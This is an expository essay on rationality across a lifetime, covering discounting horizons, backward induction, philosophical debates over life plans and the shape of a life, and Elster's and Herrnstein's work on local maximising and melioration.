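# Rationality over a whole lifetime and goal-directed behaviour over short horizons

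## Horizons, plans and lifetime goals

The theory of rational choice deals mostly with single decisions, such as which car to buy, which job to take or where to invest money. A life contains many such decisions, usually made for short-term goals, and it eventually ends. Philosophers ask whether these choices can, or should, add up to something that makes sense as a whole. Economists study the same problem in saving and spending, biologists in foraging and breeding, and computer scientists in programs that choose a sequence of actions, whether or not the length of the run is known.

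Daniel Little (2015), in *Rationality over the long term*, argues that an agent may be "locally rational at every step and yet globally irrational". Each choice can be sensible when the agent makes it, yet the series can end far from the goals the agent had set. Little was thinking of large undertakings, such as those of Lincoln in 1861 and of Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German theologian executed for opposing the Nazis. Under the standard theory, an agent facing a one-off choice should learn about the options, weigh their costs, risks and rewards, and take the one with the greatest expected satisfaction. Little doubts that this is a complete account of acting rationally over years, partly because such projects involve moral commitments throughout and partly because carrying them out changes the person.

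He gives no example of the paradox, but small ones are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) takes one from the philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman. Someone with an important memo to write takes a break and starts surfing the web. No single extra second online will keep her from writing the memo, but enough of them will leave her no time for it. The problem arises even though she knows all this. The answer to Little's question therefore seems to be yes, at least if being rational at a step means taking whatever looks best at that step.

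### Purposes and how far they reach

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make explaining behaviour by what it is for scientifically respectable, without appealing to what goes on inside the agent. They counted active behaviour as purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving thing stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly motion has no such final condition.

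Purpose in this sense does not require looking ahead. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to and, as far as anyone can tell, does not predict where a moving source is going. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which Rosenblueth and colleagues called first-order prediction. They called throwing a stone at a moving target second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. They guessed, without experimental evidence, that people differ from other mammals in managing much higher orders.

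The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe started from the agent's own account of an action. She held that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains. Suppose a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is pumping water, and asked why he is pumping, he says he is refilling the house's supply. The early answers redescribe what he is already doing, but further questions often lead to things he has not yet done, and those answers give the intention with which he acts. The chain of answers has to stop somewhere, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that it ends in something the agent does for its own sake, and that idle behaviour has no further end.

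This gives a purpose a reach in time, the distance from the present to the last thing in the chain. For the man at the pump, that last thing may be this evening's baths. An agent's *horizon* is how far ahead it counts consequences when it chooses, which can differ from the reach of its purpose. The man could pump for tonight's baths and still take into account that the well may run dry in August. If he does not, his horizon is as short as his purpose, and explaining why he pumps would not reveal a mistake.

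### Three kinds of horizon

Horizons differ in how they change over time. A tenant whose lease ends on 30 June has a *fixed lifetime* in the flat. Painting the kitchen may be worth the trouble in January and pointless in May, because the time left shrinks as the end date approaches. A household that always plans meals for the coming seven days has a *sliding horizon*, which moves forward one day each day and so never gets closer. A café owner deciding whether to pay for engraved glasses faces a *random end*. A customer may drop any glass on any day, and a glass that has lasted a year is about as likely to break tomorrow as a new one. The chance of the end coming in the next period, given survival so far, is the *hazard rate*.

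None of these fits a human life exactly. People do not know when they will die, and even for machines a fixed lifetime can be awkward because, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out, how long someone is willing to run a system often depends on how well it performs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* remarks that people of age $k$ seldom plan for more than about the next $k$ years. This aside has no data behind it, but it describes a horizon that lengthens with age, which none of the three does.

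Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, express all three kinds in one notation. Their agent receives a reward $r_t$ at each date $t$, and in period $k$ it values what lies ahead at

$$\sum_{t \ge k} d_t^k \, r_t .$$

The *discount weight* $d_t^k$ is the weight that an agent choosing in period $k$ gives to date $t$. With a fixed lifetime of $m$ periods, every date up to $m$ has weight 1 and every later date has weight 0. With a sliding horizon of $H$ periods, the present period and the next $H-1$ have weight 1, and later periods have weight 0. If the lifetime ends at random with a constant hazard rate, the weight on each date is the chance that the agent will still be there, so each further period of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor $\gamma$.

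| Horizon | Weights on dates 1 to 5, seen from period 1 | Weights on dates 2 to 5, seen from period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of four periods | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Sliding horizon of two periods | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Random end, hazard rate 10% | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 |

With a hazard rate of 10%, the weights over an endless future add up to ten, so the agent in effect has about ten periods ahead of it, however old it is. An agent with a random end therefore also has a typical distance of foresight, $1/(1-\gamma)$, even though its weights have no cut-off date.

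### Plans, policies and changes of mind

Lattimore and Hutter define a *policy* as a mapping from histories to actions, so it gives the next action for everything that could have happened so far. A *plan* is the course the agent now intends to follow, and in ordinary life it leaves much undecided. The philosopher Joe Mintoff treats a plan as an enlarged intention and a life plan as a greatly enlarged plan. Whether a rational life needs a life plan is a separate dispute.

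The *lifetime objective* is the standard for ranking whole lives or whole runs of choices. Most formal work takes it to be a sum of the value in each period. This ranking is fixed, unlike the discount weights an agent uses when it chooses, which may differ from day to day. The two are easy to confuse because both can take the form of a weighted sum.

An agent is *time consistent* if the plan it judges best now is still the one it judges best later, unless new information arrives. Lattimore and Hutter use a strict version, which requires that in every environment and after every history, the weights of any period reached so far pick out the same best action. In their example of a failure, many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, even though they have learned nothing in the meantime. The tenant who gives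 up on painting in May is a different case, because she could already have said in January that painting in May would be pointless.

An agent whose judgement shifts in this way may or may not foresee the shift. A *naive planner* makes its best plan without foreseeing that it will later change that plan. A *sophisticated planner* foresees its later choices and picks the best of the plans it would follow.

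*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) states that a fixed finite lifetime is time consistent, but a sliding horizon of constant size is not. It attributes the inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. The weights in the table suggest why the sliding horizon is inconsistent. Between periods 1 and 2, the sliding agent's weight on date 3 rises from 0 to 1, while its weight on date 2 does not change. In the other two rows, the weights on later dates keep their proportions.

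### Working back from the last period

Suppose an agent has 64 units of food and four periods to live. The food does not spoil or earn interest, and no more will come. Eating $c$ units in a period gives a utility of $\ln c$, so doubling a meal always adds about 0.69. An extra unit therefore matters far more to a hungry agent than to a full one, and a period with no food counts as infinitely bad. The lifetime objective is the sum of the four utilities. Economists call this a cake-eating problem. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I*, a teaching text that uses a version with no last period, presents it as the question of how much to enjoy today and how much to leave for later.

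*Backward induction* solves such a problem from its last step to its first. Let $V_n(x)$ be the *continuation value*, the most utility the agent can get over the rest of its lifetime when it has $x$ units and $n$ periods left.

With one period left there is nothing to save for, so the agent eats everything and $V_1(x) = \ln x$.

With two periods left, the agent chooses $c$ to maximise $\ln c + \ln(x-c)$. Eating a little more now adds utility at the rate $1/c$ and reduces next period's utility at the rate $1/(x-c)$. These rates are equal when $c = x/2$, so the agent splits the food in half and $V_2(x) = 2\ln(x/2)$.

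With three periods left, the agent need not think about the last two meals separately, because $V_2$ already contains the best way of arranging them. It maximises $\ln c + 2\ln\big((x-c)/2\big)$. The gain is again $1/c$, the cost is now $2/(x-c)$, and the answer is $c = x/3$. One more round of the same reasoning gives $x/4$ with four periods left. Each step has the form

$$V_n(x) = \max_c \,\big[\ln c + V_{n-1}(x-c)\big],$$

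and its solution is to eat $x/n$.

Working forwards from 64 units, the agent eats a quarter (16) and has 48 left. It then eats a third of that, half of the remaining 32, and finally the last 16. It eats 16 units in every period, for a lifetime total of $4\ln 16 \approx 11.09$. Eating 40 units in the first period and 8 in each later period would give about 9.93.

The example also shows the difference between a plan and a policy. The plan is "16, 16, 16, 16", while the policy is "divide what is left by the number of periods left". If mice get into the store after the first meal and take 18 of the remaining 48 units, the plan can no longer be followed. The policy still works, and the agent eats 10 of the remaining 30 units in each of the three periods left. This change is compatible with time consistency because the agent is responding to new information.

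The mathematician Richard Bellman built a general theory on this kind of reasoning, and in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) he called its basis the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decisions of an optimal policy are, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that results. In the food example, if some other division of the remaining 48 units gave more utility than 16, 16 and 16, the agent could switch to it and raise the lifetime total, so the original plan would not have been the best one.

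Bellman's interest was partly practical. The classical method is to list every possible sequence of decisions and compare their returns. Even in this toy problem, with whole units and at least one unit per period, there are 39,711 ways to eat the food. Backward induction replaces the list with three small problems that have one unknown each. Bellman stressed that an agent that knows what to do in its present state never has to know its later decisions. It can look one step ahead and still act well over its whole lifetime if it has the right continuation value for wherever the step leads, though in real cases most of the difficulty is in finding that value.

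The principle also assumes that the standard of value stays the same throughout. *A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) makes this point for weights that depend only on delay. If the weights fall at a constant rate, the solution that is optimal at the start stays optimal. If they fall in any other way, the agent has a different optimum at each later moment, and the solution computed at the start describes what the agent at that time would like its later selves to do.

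### Three questions about a series of choices

Little's phrase "globally irrational" combines two separate questions, whether an agent carries out its plans and whether its choices fit its lifetime objective. An agent can do either without the other. Suppose the agent with 64 units halves the weight on utility with each period of delay. It will plan to eat roughly 34, 17, 9 and 4 units, and it will stick to this plan because its weights fall at a constant rate. But the equal-weight sum of its utility will be about 9.96 instead of 11.09. With some luck, an agent could also meet its lifetime objective without following its plans. It might intend in every period to hold a feast in the next one, put the feast off each time, and end up having eaten 16 units a period without ever meaning to.

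Asking whether choices fit a lifetime objective also presupposes that the agent has one. The food example stipulates one. *A fresh approach to life plans* (2016), Little's follow-up, imagines a 20-year-old student named Miguel who has to decide how much income, family and place will matter to him in twenty years. He cannot work this out from his present preferences, because he is not yet the person who will hold the later ones. Little suggests that people like Miguel choose over short periods and let a few higher-level goals influence those choices. He concedes that this will not optimise over a full lifetime, but thinks it may be the only feasible approach given the effort of gathering information and assessing scenarios. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for a more extreme case, a person so fragmented over time that she has no lasting concerns. Inconsistency may be inevitable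 for such a person, and there is no lifetime standard by which to judge her choices.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires any of this. *Rational choice*, a paper in the philosophy of decision, holds that choice behaviour is rational only if every outcome it permits through a sequence of decisions is one the agent would have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes. The web-surfer with the unwritten memo fails that test. Brian Hedden, in his book *Reasons Without Persons*, holds that norms for a single moment can explain everything a theory of rationality has to explain. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) replies that at least one norm must link different times, namely the norm to fill in the details of one's partial plans. If Hedden is right, an agent that eats 40 of its 64 units in the first period, because that is what it then prefers on reflection,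 may have made no error of reason, even though this leaves 8 units for each of the next three periods.

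## Must a rational life follow a plan?

The agent with 64 units of food was given its lifetime objective, but a person has to choose one, and the traditional advice is to do so by making a plan for life. Aristotle gave this advice in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where he wrote that anyone able to live by his own choice should adopt some goal for the good life, such as honour, reputation, wealth or culture, and keep it in view in everything he does. He thought it extremely foolish not to. Mintoff (2009) defends a version of this advice against several modern critics. How much of this advice is right depends a good deal on how demanding one takes a plan to be.

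### Rawls and the plan a person would choose

The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, holds that a person's rational plan determines what is good for them. A plan is rational if it is consistent with the principles of rational choice and is the one the person would choose, from all the plans that are, with "full deliberative rationality". This means knowing the relevant facts and having thought carefully about the consequences.

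Rawls's principles are modest. A person should use the most effective means to an aim. If two plans have roughly the same aims, she should take the one more likely to succeed. She should also prefer a plan that achieves everything another would and more, so someone who could do in Paris everything she wants to do in Rome, and other things too, should go to Paris. Often each plan achieves something the other does not, so neither is better in this way. Rawls accepts that his principles leave a group of plans that are better than all the others but not better than each other, and that the person has to choose among them by reflection.

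He also thinks a rational plan makes some provision even for death, but becomes vaguer the further ahead it goes, and so is not a detailed blueprint. Someone who may later want one of several things, but does not yet know which, should keep them all open, other things equal.

Rawls's definition depends on what a person *would* choose. Steinfath (2023) points out in *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life* that this makes the plan a test of how good a life is, whether or not anyone planned it. By this test, a woman who has lived happily on impulse has had a good life only if it matches a plan she would have chosen with ideal information. Aristotle, by contrast, was telling people to make a plan.

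### How separate aims become one plan

Mintoff is concerned with plans that people actually have. A life plan, in his account, governs nearly everything a person does over a significant part of her life, though it need not cover childhood or retirement. He gives it six features, most of which he adapts from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman on intention:

- It has a single object, which may combine several aims.
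- It ultimately controls what she does, usually by way of smaller plans for the day or the year.
- It is stable but revocable. She treats the question of how to live as closed, and reopens it only when something important changes.
- It leads her to form further intentions as she works out means and steps.
- It constrains all her other plans, and no other plan constrains it.
- It is partial, and often has layers, with broad aims above specific ones.

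This kind of control still allows a woman with a life plan to go for an afternoon walk just for the sake of it. Her reason for walking is not that it will make her life go better, but she would stay at home if she thought it would make her life go worse.

The first feature looks the hardest to satisfy, since most people want more than one thing, such as an academic career and a family. Mintoff answers with the example of a triathlon. One man swims 2 km, cycles 50 km and runs 10 km, doing each with no thought for the others. Another man covers the same distances, but he holds back in the water because he has a long ride ahead, and he paces each leg to finish all three in good time. Only the second man is completing a triathlon, because the way he pursues each of his three aims depends on the other two, which makes them parts of a single aim. A career and a family can be connected in the same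 way if a parent decides how far to take each in light of the other and tries to do well enough at both together.

### Is a life a day writ large?

Mintoff does not claim that planned lives always turn out better. An easy-going man may drift into a job, a marriage and children that happen to suit him, and a woman who takes whatever comes may improvise as well as a good jazz musician. His claim is that it is unwise to count on that sort of luck or talent. The main argument he offers for planning runs as follows:

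1. Everyday aims conflict. Anyone who pursued each in isolation would risk doing badly at all of them, so people decide in outline what they most want from a day and let this guide them.
2. A life is a day writ large. People also have highest aims, which they take more seriously than their everyday ones, and these conflict too.
3. The same reasons therefore commit them to deciding in outline, and subject to revision, what they want from their lives.

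The first premise is hard to deny. The second is right about scarcity, because a career and a family compete for years much as errands compete for hours. But by the age of thirty a person has had nearly 11,000 days on which to practise planning, whereas nobody gets to practise on a whole life. A person also has much the same tastes at supper as at breakfast, while Little's student Miguel may not have the same ones at 40 as at 20. And a day's plan takes its aims from outside the day. Someone who drops her errands to sit with a sick friend can justify this by how much the friendship matters to her. A life plan has nothing outside it to supply its aims, so it has to set them as well as arrange them.

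Mintoff argues that failing to coordinate is an even greater folly over a life, because so much more is at stake. But higher stakes also make it worse to commit early to the wrong plan, and his own account of when planning makes sense allows for this. A plan makes the planner's later conduct predictable but leaves her less open to whatever turns up in between, so it is worth making only if her information is good and unlikely to change. That is usually true for a single day. Two of the five objections below concern whether it is true for a life, so the second premise cannot support the argument until Mintoff has answered them.

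### Five objections

Michael Slote argued that love is largely outside our rational control but essential to a flourishing life. If so, a wise person might do better without a life plan. Mintoff replies by distinguishing two ways in which one aim can depend on another. An aim is *motivated* by a larger one if the person pursues it for the sake of the larger one, as when a runner buys shoes for a triathlon. It is merely *subordinate* if she would give it up once she decided that it did not contribute to the larger one. In his example, a girl eats sweets because she likes the taste, but her father is watching and would stop her if he thought they were harming her. Love can be subordinate to a plan in the same way, if the lover has enough self-control not to pursue a match she thinks is bad. Michael Pendlebury asked who would want a well-controlled liaison instead of a passion that grows of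 its own accord. Mintoff answers that gardeners who dislike trained trees still stop their trees from overshadowing one another. This seems right, but it means that the plan does little more than rule out bad matches, and does not guide anyone towards love.

Charles Larmore objects that coming upon a good "of which we had no inkling" is itself part of what makes life worth living, and nobody can plan such a discovery. Mintoff points out that a revocable plan allows for conversions. He also doubts that surprise is worth so much. A new passion late in life may bring frustration because too little time is left to pursue it properly, and if the new good really is greater, it would have been better to know about it from the start.

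In a review of *The Autonomy of Morality*, which contains a version of Larmore's essay, Kraut defends Rawls on other grounds. Parents should not want to know in every detail how their children will turn out, but they can say afterwards that they would have planned it that way if planning had been necessary. That is all Rawls's test requires. This defence does not support Aristotle's advice, however, because nobody can be guided by a plan she recognises only in retrospect. Steinfath is suspicious even of the test. Rawls counts a decision to have no plan as a plan, and Steinfath thinks this comes close to a paradoxical attempt to make the unexpected look foreseeable.

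The world may also change too much for planning to be useful. Pendlebury lists things nobody can predict or control, including whom we meet, our health, and how people react to us in a crisis. Larmore did not think this objection fatal, since people can choose ends that bad luck cannot easily affect, as the Stoics did with virtue and the Epicureans with tranquillity. Mintoff thinks such ends require too much sacrifice. The Stoics recommended emotional detachment from other people, the Epicureans would have given up most food beyond bread and water, and neither virtue nor tranquillity is really safe from failure. He relies instead on people living in a stable society, which offers ready-made ways of life whose results they can observe in their families and friends.

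Mintoff gives a similar answer to the worry that our values will change. Slote remarked that people tend to become wise only after making the mistakes that teach them. Mintoff thinks people can get round this through what he calls conservative reflection. They start from ready-made ways of living, judge them by the values they learned from their parents and their society, and choose one to which they prefer no other. He thinks they can then decide well enough whether to have children, even though they won't know in detail why the decision was good until later. This is his least convincing reply. Even if most parents are glad they had children, a particular woman cannot know from that whether she would be. Choosing on behalf of values one does not yet hold is also a separate problem. Mintoff makes a large concession too, because he exempts children, people with few real options because of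 poverty or a rigidly traditional society, and anyone living through great upheaval, which limits Aristotle's advice to people in fortunate circumstances.

The last complaint is that planners are dreary. Slote and Larmore said this only of children, and Mintoff extends it to adults because he suspects it motivates much of the resistance to life plans. Slote does discuss one adult case, an academic without tenure whose husband has a tenured post in the same city. If she decides now that she would live apart from him to keep her career, she may begin to withdraw from him. If she decides that she would stay, she may put less into her work. Slote thinks deciding in advance would only be a sign of fear. Mintoff replies that wanting control is no weakness in a craftsman, and that the mistake lies in planning too early. The case also raises a practical problem, because either decision could damage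 something she is trying to keep. Rawls's advice to keep alternatives open also favours waiting, so one can accept Slote's verdict and still believe in rational plans.

### Partial plans, and lives built piece by piece

Bratman's account of planning requires much less than a plan for life. According to Steinfath, Bratman thinks plans solve three problems of coordination: people have desires they cannot all satisfy at once, they have to arrange what they do over time, and they have to fit in with others. People also often have no time to deliberate when they need to act, so deciding beforehand helps, and it gives some protection against temptation. Suppose a woman decides in March to move to Lisbon in the autumn. Her landlord and her employer can now make arrangements, and she can stop comparing cities. She still has to find a flat, but she can leave the choice of district until the summer.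 Her plan is incomplete, partly because she cannot see that far ahead, and layered, because the smaller decisions come under the larger one.

This is a middle position, since an agent can have many such plans without having one that covers them all. Bratman does not extend his theory to life plans. Whether rationality ever requires an agent to keep to a plan once she has made it is a separate question.

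The rival picture has no overall plan, even in outline. In *Rationality over the long term*, Little considers the possibility that people build their lives like Neurath's raft, from whatever materials are at hand. The image comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared knowledge to a ship that its sailors have to rebuild at sea. On this picture, opportunities, short-term decisions and chance involvements would determine the course of a life. The person would make sense of it as a developing story and would deliberate only at a local scale.

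*Choosing Ends*, by Schmidtz, explains how someone could rationally acquire even her ultimate aims. In its example, Kate is a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life but wants to have something to do. Schmidtz calls this desire a maieutic end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Kate settles on surgery, and in time she pursues it for its own sake. She then no longer has the aim of finding a career, because she has achieved it. She had a good reason to choose surgery and did not need to derive that aim from a larger plan.

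Kate is not deciding purely locally, though, since wanting a career is already an aim that reaches decades ahead. Nothing in her story ensures that the career, marriage and home town she acquires one by one will fit together. Mintoff's triathlete faces a similar problem, because how hard to swim depends on the cycling and running still to come.

Steinfath instead looks for unity in what he calls ways of being, such as being generous or being a good teacher. Nobody becomes generous on a particular date or finishes being generous, and becoming generous changes a person in ways she could not have imagined beforehand. A plan, by contrast, is over once it succeeds, so a life made up of plans needs a constant supply of new goals. He accepts that modern life requires some planning but thinks how people plan depends on what kind of people they are. That is plausible, but a generous teacher with job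 offers in two cities still has to choose one, and her generosity may not settle which.

### What would a life plan maximise?

The triathlete can judge his plan by his total time. Mintoff does not think a career and a family have a common measure like this, although he points out that people make reasoned choices between unlike things every day. The usual lifetime objective, a sum over periods, requires much more than the ability to make such choices.

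Rawls does not quite agree with this either. He holds that the date of a benefit alone makes no difference to its importance. But, as Steinfath notes, he prefers a life that improves to one that declines, even if both contain the same total enjoyment and a plain sum would therefore rank them equally.

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, uses this preference to argue that the value of a life is not the sum of the values of its stages. One life starts with deprivation and setbacks and rises to success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and slides into misery. With made-up numbers for four stages of life, the first might go 2, 4, 6, 8 and the second 8, 6, 4, 2. Both add up to 20, yet Velleman expects most people to think the rising life better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, calls this the shape of a life hypothesis.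 Velleman's argument requires only that the preference be reasonable, even if some people don't share it, because the preference would simply be a mistake if the value of a life were a sum.

One way to keep judging a life by adding up its stages is to give later years more weight, and Slote proposed something like this. If the last two stages count double, the rising life scores 34 and the declining one 26. Velleman replies first that timing is not all that matters. Suppose a politician has to choose between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties, and knows nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that he would not care which he got. He would care if he learned that the late success would crown a long climb, or that the early one would come before a collapse. Velleman's second reply is that weighting still allows one stage to make up for another. If the declining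 life had started at 17 instead of 8, it would score 35 and beat the rising one. Velleman thinks that no amount of early happiness can offset some bad turns in a life.

In Velleman's view, the value of a life depends on how its events are related. A politician who struggles for years and then wins an election has earned his reward, whereas the same struggle contributes nothing if he wins the lottery instead, even if he is equally well off from then on. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage may lay the foundation for a happy marriage to the same person, or they may be wasted years followed by a happy marriage to someone else. Velleman concludes that no formula using only the amounts of momentary well-being and their order could give the value of a life. His argument relies heavily on reactions to cases, and someone who thinks the second marriage story is no worse than the first has not made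 an obvious error.

Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, still add up well-being across moments, but they change what counts at each moment. They include three things: how well off a person is at that moment considered by itself, its value in light of her past, and its value in light of her actual or possible expectations. Winning a Nobel Prize may give a scientist little pleasure if she is numb with surprise. But from then on, it is always true that her work led to the prize, and this can add to her well-being at every moment, whether or not she thinks about it. The politician's election victory can be worth more than the lottery win for the same reason. If so, Velleman's two lives need not have equal sums.

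Velleman would object that how well someone is doing now is a fact about the present, but Hersch and Weltman can answer that having a certain past is also a present fact about that person. If the value of the prize builds up moment by moment, though, their view awkwardly implies that a scientist who dies a day after winning it gets far less from it than one who lives another thirty years, unless the theory credits most of the value at once. A chapter with the same title as Velleman's, *Well-Being and Time*, defends a stricter kind of summing, in which narrative counts only when it affects experience. By that standard, the two marriage stories are equally good unless they feel different to live through.

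For someone deciding what to do next, Velleman's view and Hersch and Weltman's have much the same effect. The agent with the food needed to know only how much it had left and for how many periods. If the past affects what later events are worth, a person must also consider what has already happened to her. Backward induction can still work if she can rank whole lives, but each possible history needs its own continuation value. With only ten kinds of year, there would be ten billion possible first decades.

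## Local and global maximising

Nobody could work out a separate continuation value for each of ten billion decades. A much simpler rule is to take whatever looks best at each step. How well this rule works over a whole life depends on how each step affects later ones.

### Elster's two machines

The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, describes two idealised machines. The locally maximising machine is a simplified picture of natural selection. A population receives a stream of small, random mutations. A mutation spreads through the whole population if it helps the first organism that has it to leave more descendants, and otherwise it dies out. Each mutation that spreads changes which further ones would help. If no possible mutation would help, the population is at a local maximum and stays there, even if a much better design exists. The order in which the mutations occur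 may decide which local maximum the population reaches.

Natural selection maximises only locally, so it cannot do two things that Elster thinks are crucial to human choice. The first is *waiting*, or refusing a gain now to take a larger one later. Suppose a protein has three possible forms, and B is better than A, and C better than B. A single mutation can turn A into B or into C, but no single mutation can turn B into C. If B turns up first, it spreads, and the population can no longer get to C. The second is an *indirect strategy*, or accepting a loss now to make a later gain possible. Suppose instead that B is worse than A, C is better than A, and the only way from A to C is through B. Then B dies out whenever it appears, and C never comes about.

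Whether either strategy is worthwhile depends on how much time is left. Suppose an agent has ten periods to live and, in the waiting case, A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 3 units per period. Taking B at once gives 20 units. Refusing it and getting C after $t$ periods gives $30-2t$, which is better only if C arrives in fewer than five periods. The indirect strategy gives the same totals if A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 3. Staying at A gives 20, and spending $t$ periods at B on the way to C gives $30-2t$. If $t$ is three, both strategies give 24, but an agent with a horizon of five periods would reject them because they would give 9 units instead of 10 in that time.

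Elster suggests that human beings are globally maximising machines. He credits the idea to Leibniz, who thought that only people can step back in order to jump further. His simplest example of an indirect strategy is investment, in which people consume less now to have more later. His example of waiting is the patent system, which slows the spread of existing inventions so that there will be more of them to spread.

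Elster grants that natural selection sometimes reaches a global maximum. A duplicated gene can mutate into a useless form and then into a better one, and when the climate changes, a structure that evolved for one use may turn out to suit another. Elster regards the second route as luck because no general mechanism produces it. Stevens (2008), in *The Evolutionary Biology of Decision Making*, agrees that selection is not a globally optimising process, but says it does bring organisms to fitness optima given enough time, genetic variation and a constant environment. A local process need not produce short-sighted results, since it can give animals short-range goals that serve their lifetime reproduction well. Elster himself believes that selection produced the human ability to maximise globally.

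People often fail to use that ability, so Elster's claim is about what to presume. He holds that a special explanation is needed when a person fails to reach a global maximum or when an organism succeeds. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, reads this as a rule about the burden of proof, under which anyone who departs from a field's usual kind of explanation must specify a mechanism. A few bad decisions cannot refute this presumption, but it would be much less useful if people failed regularly and in the same way.

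An agent can maximise globally while choosing one step at a time, as Bellman's agent does, if it counts continuation values. In the waiting example, A is worth less than B in the present period but keeps C available. An agent that ignores the value of keeping C available is maximising locally, however carefully it compares A with B.

### An option that pays more and earns less

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein thought that people and animals regularly fail to maximise globally. According to his theory of *melioration*, they shift towards whichever option is currently more rewarding and ignore how their choices affect later rewards. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) illustrates this with someone who has unlimited free caviar and hamburger. Caviar becomes less enjoyable the more of it she has eaten lately, but hamburger does not. If she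 has caviar whenever she would enjoy it more at that moment, she will keep choosing it until it is no better than hamburger. She would enjoy her meals more overall if she rationed the caviar. The paper calls such an effect of a person's choices on her own later rewards an internality, by analogy with an externality, which falls on other people.

The theory grew out of the matching law, the observation that animals tend to divide their time between two food sources in proportion to the rewards they get from each. If a pigeon spends times $T_1$ and $T_2$ at two keys and gets $R_1$ and $R_2$ rewards, matching means that $T_1/T_2 = R_1/R_2$. This is the same as $R_1/T_1 = R_2/T_2$, so both keys give rewards at the same rate, and a pigeon that always moves to the key with the higher rate has no reason to change how it divides its time. *The active time model of concurrent choice* points out that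 the theory does not specify the stretch of time over which the animal calculates these rates.

A numerical example shows how much melioration can cost. An agent repeatedly chooses between A and B, and $x$ is the share of A among its last $N$ choices. A pays $5-4x$ and B pays $4-4x$. A therefore always pays 1 more than B, but choosing it lowers both payoffs for a while. The average payoff is

$$x(5-4x) + (1-x)(4-4x) = 4-3x .$$

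An agent that always takes the option with the higher immediate reward ends up choosing A every time and gets 1, while an agent that always chooses B gets 4.

Each choice of A gains 1 now but raises $x$ by $1/N$ for the next $N$ choices, which loses $4/N$ on each of them and 4 in all. Near the end of a fixed lifetime, fewer than $N$ choices remain, so part of this loss never occurs. If $m$ choices remain after the present one, and $m$ is no more than $N$, choosing A loses only $4m/N$ later. This is less than 1 when $m$ is below $N/4$, so A is then the right choice. With $N=10$, the agent should choose B until the last three choices and then switch to A.

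An agent stuck choosing A needs an indirect strategy to get out. If $N=10$ and its last ten choices were all A, staying with A pays 1 each time. If it switches to B for good, the next four choices pay 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and its total does not catch up until the sixth choice. An agent may also notice that choosing A lowers its later payoffs and still not switch. Herrnstein and colleagues use a number $\mu$ to measure how far an agent takes later effects into account, with 0 for a pure meliorator and 1 for a maximiser. Here the agent chooses A whenever 1 is greater than $4\mu$, so an agent that gives the later loss a fifth of its full weight still chooses A, as it would if it ignored the loss.

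This mistake differs slightly from the one Elster's first machine makes. The average payoff, $4-3x$, rises steadily as $x$ falls, so there is no lower peak to get stuck on. An agent that tried choosing A a little less often, waited to see what it earned, and kept every change that raised its average would reach 4 in small steps. The meliorator instead chooses A more often because it compares A with B rather than comparing different mixtures of the two.

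### Experiments with pigeons and people

In the usual animal experiment, a rat or pigeon has two places to respond. One gives a reward after a certain number of responses on average, and the other makes one available after a certain time on average. The best policy is to work mainly at the first and check the second now and then, because rewards become available at the second even while the animal is at the first. According to Herrnstein and colleagues, animals typically go to the second too often and may miss between a quarter and a third of the available rewards. They also report an exception from 1983, in which pigeons' behaviour fell between melioration and maximisation.

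Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, matching, and maximization*, used a procedure in which how a pigeon divided its time between two keys determined how often each key would give a reward in the next period. In the first condition, melioration and maximisation both predicted that the pigeons would spend between 12.5% and 25% of their time on the right key, and they did. In the second condition, melioration predicted a shift to between 75% and 87.5%. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, cite the experiment as an example of apparent irrationality in pigeons. When Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018), in *Melioration revisited*, repeated Vaughan's experiment, most of their pigeons followed the changes in local rewards. Silberberg and Ziriax (1985), in *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure*, proposed instead that the birds maximise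 over very short stretches of behaviour. That would also be a local rule, so the dispute is mostly about which local rule pigeons use.

In the first test on people, 17 subjects had ten minutes to choose repeatedly between two keys, earning two cents per choice. After each choice they had to wait. The wait was always two seconds shorter with one key than with the other, but choosing that key lengthened the waits for both over the next ten choices. Always using the quicker key earned 67% as much as never using it. None of the subjects maximised their earnings, 16 chose the quicker key more often than the other, and more than 40% chose it at least nine times out of ten.

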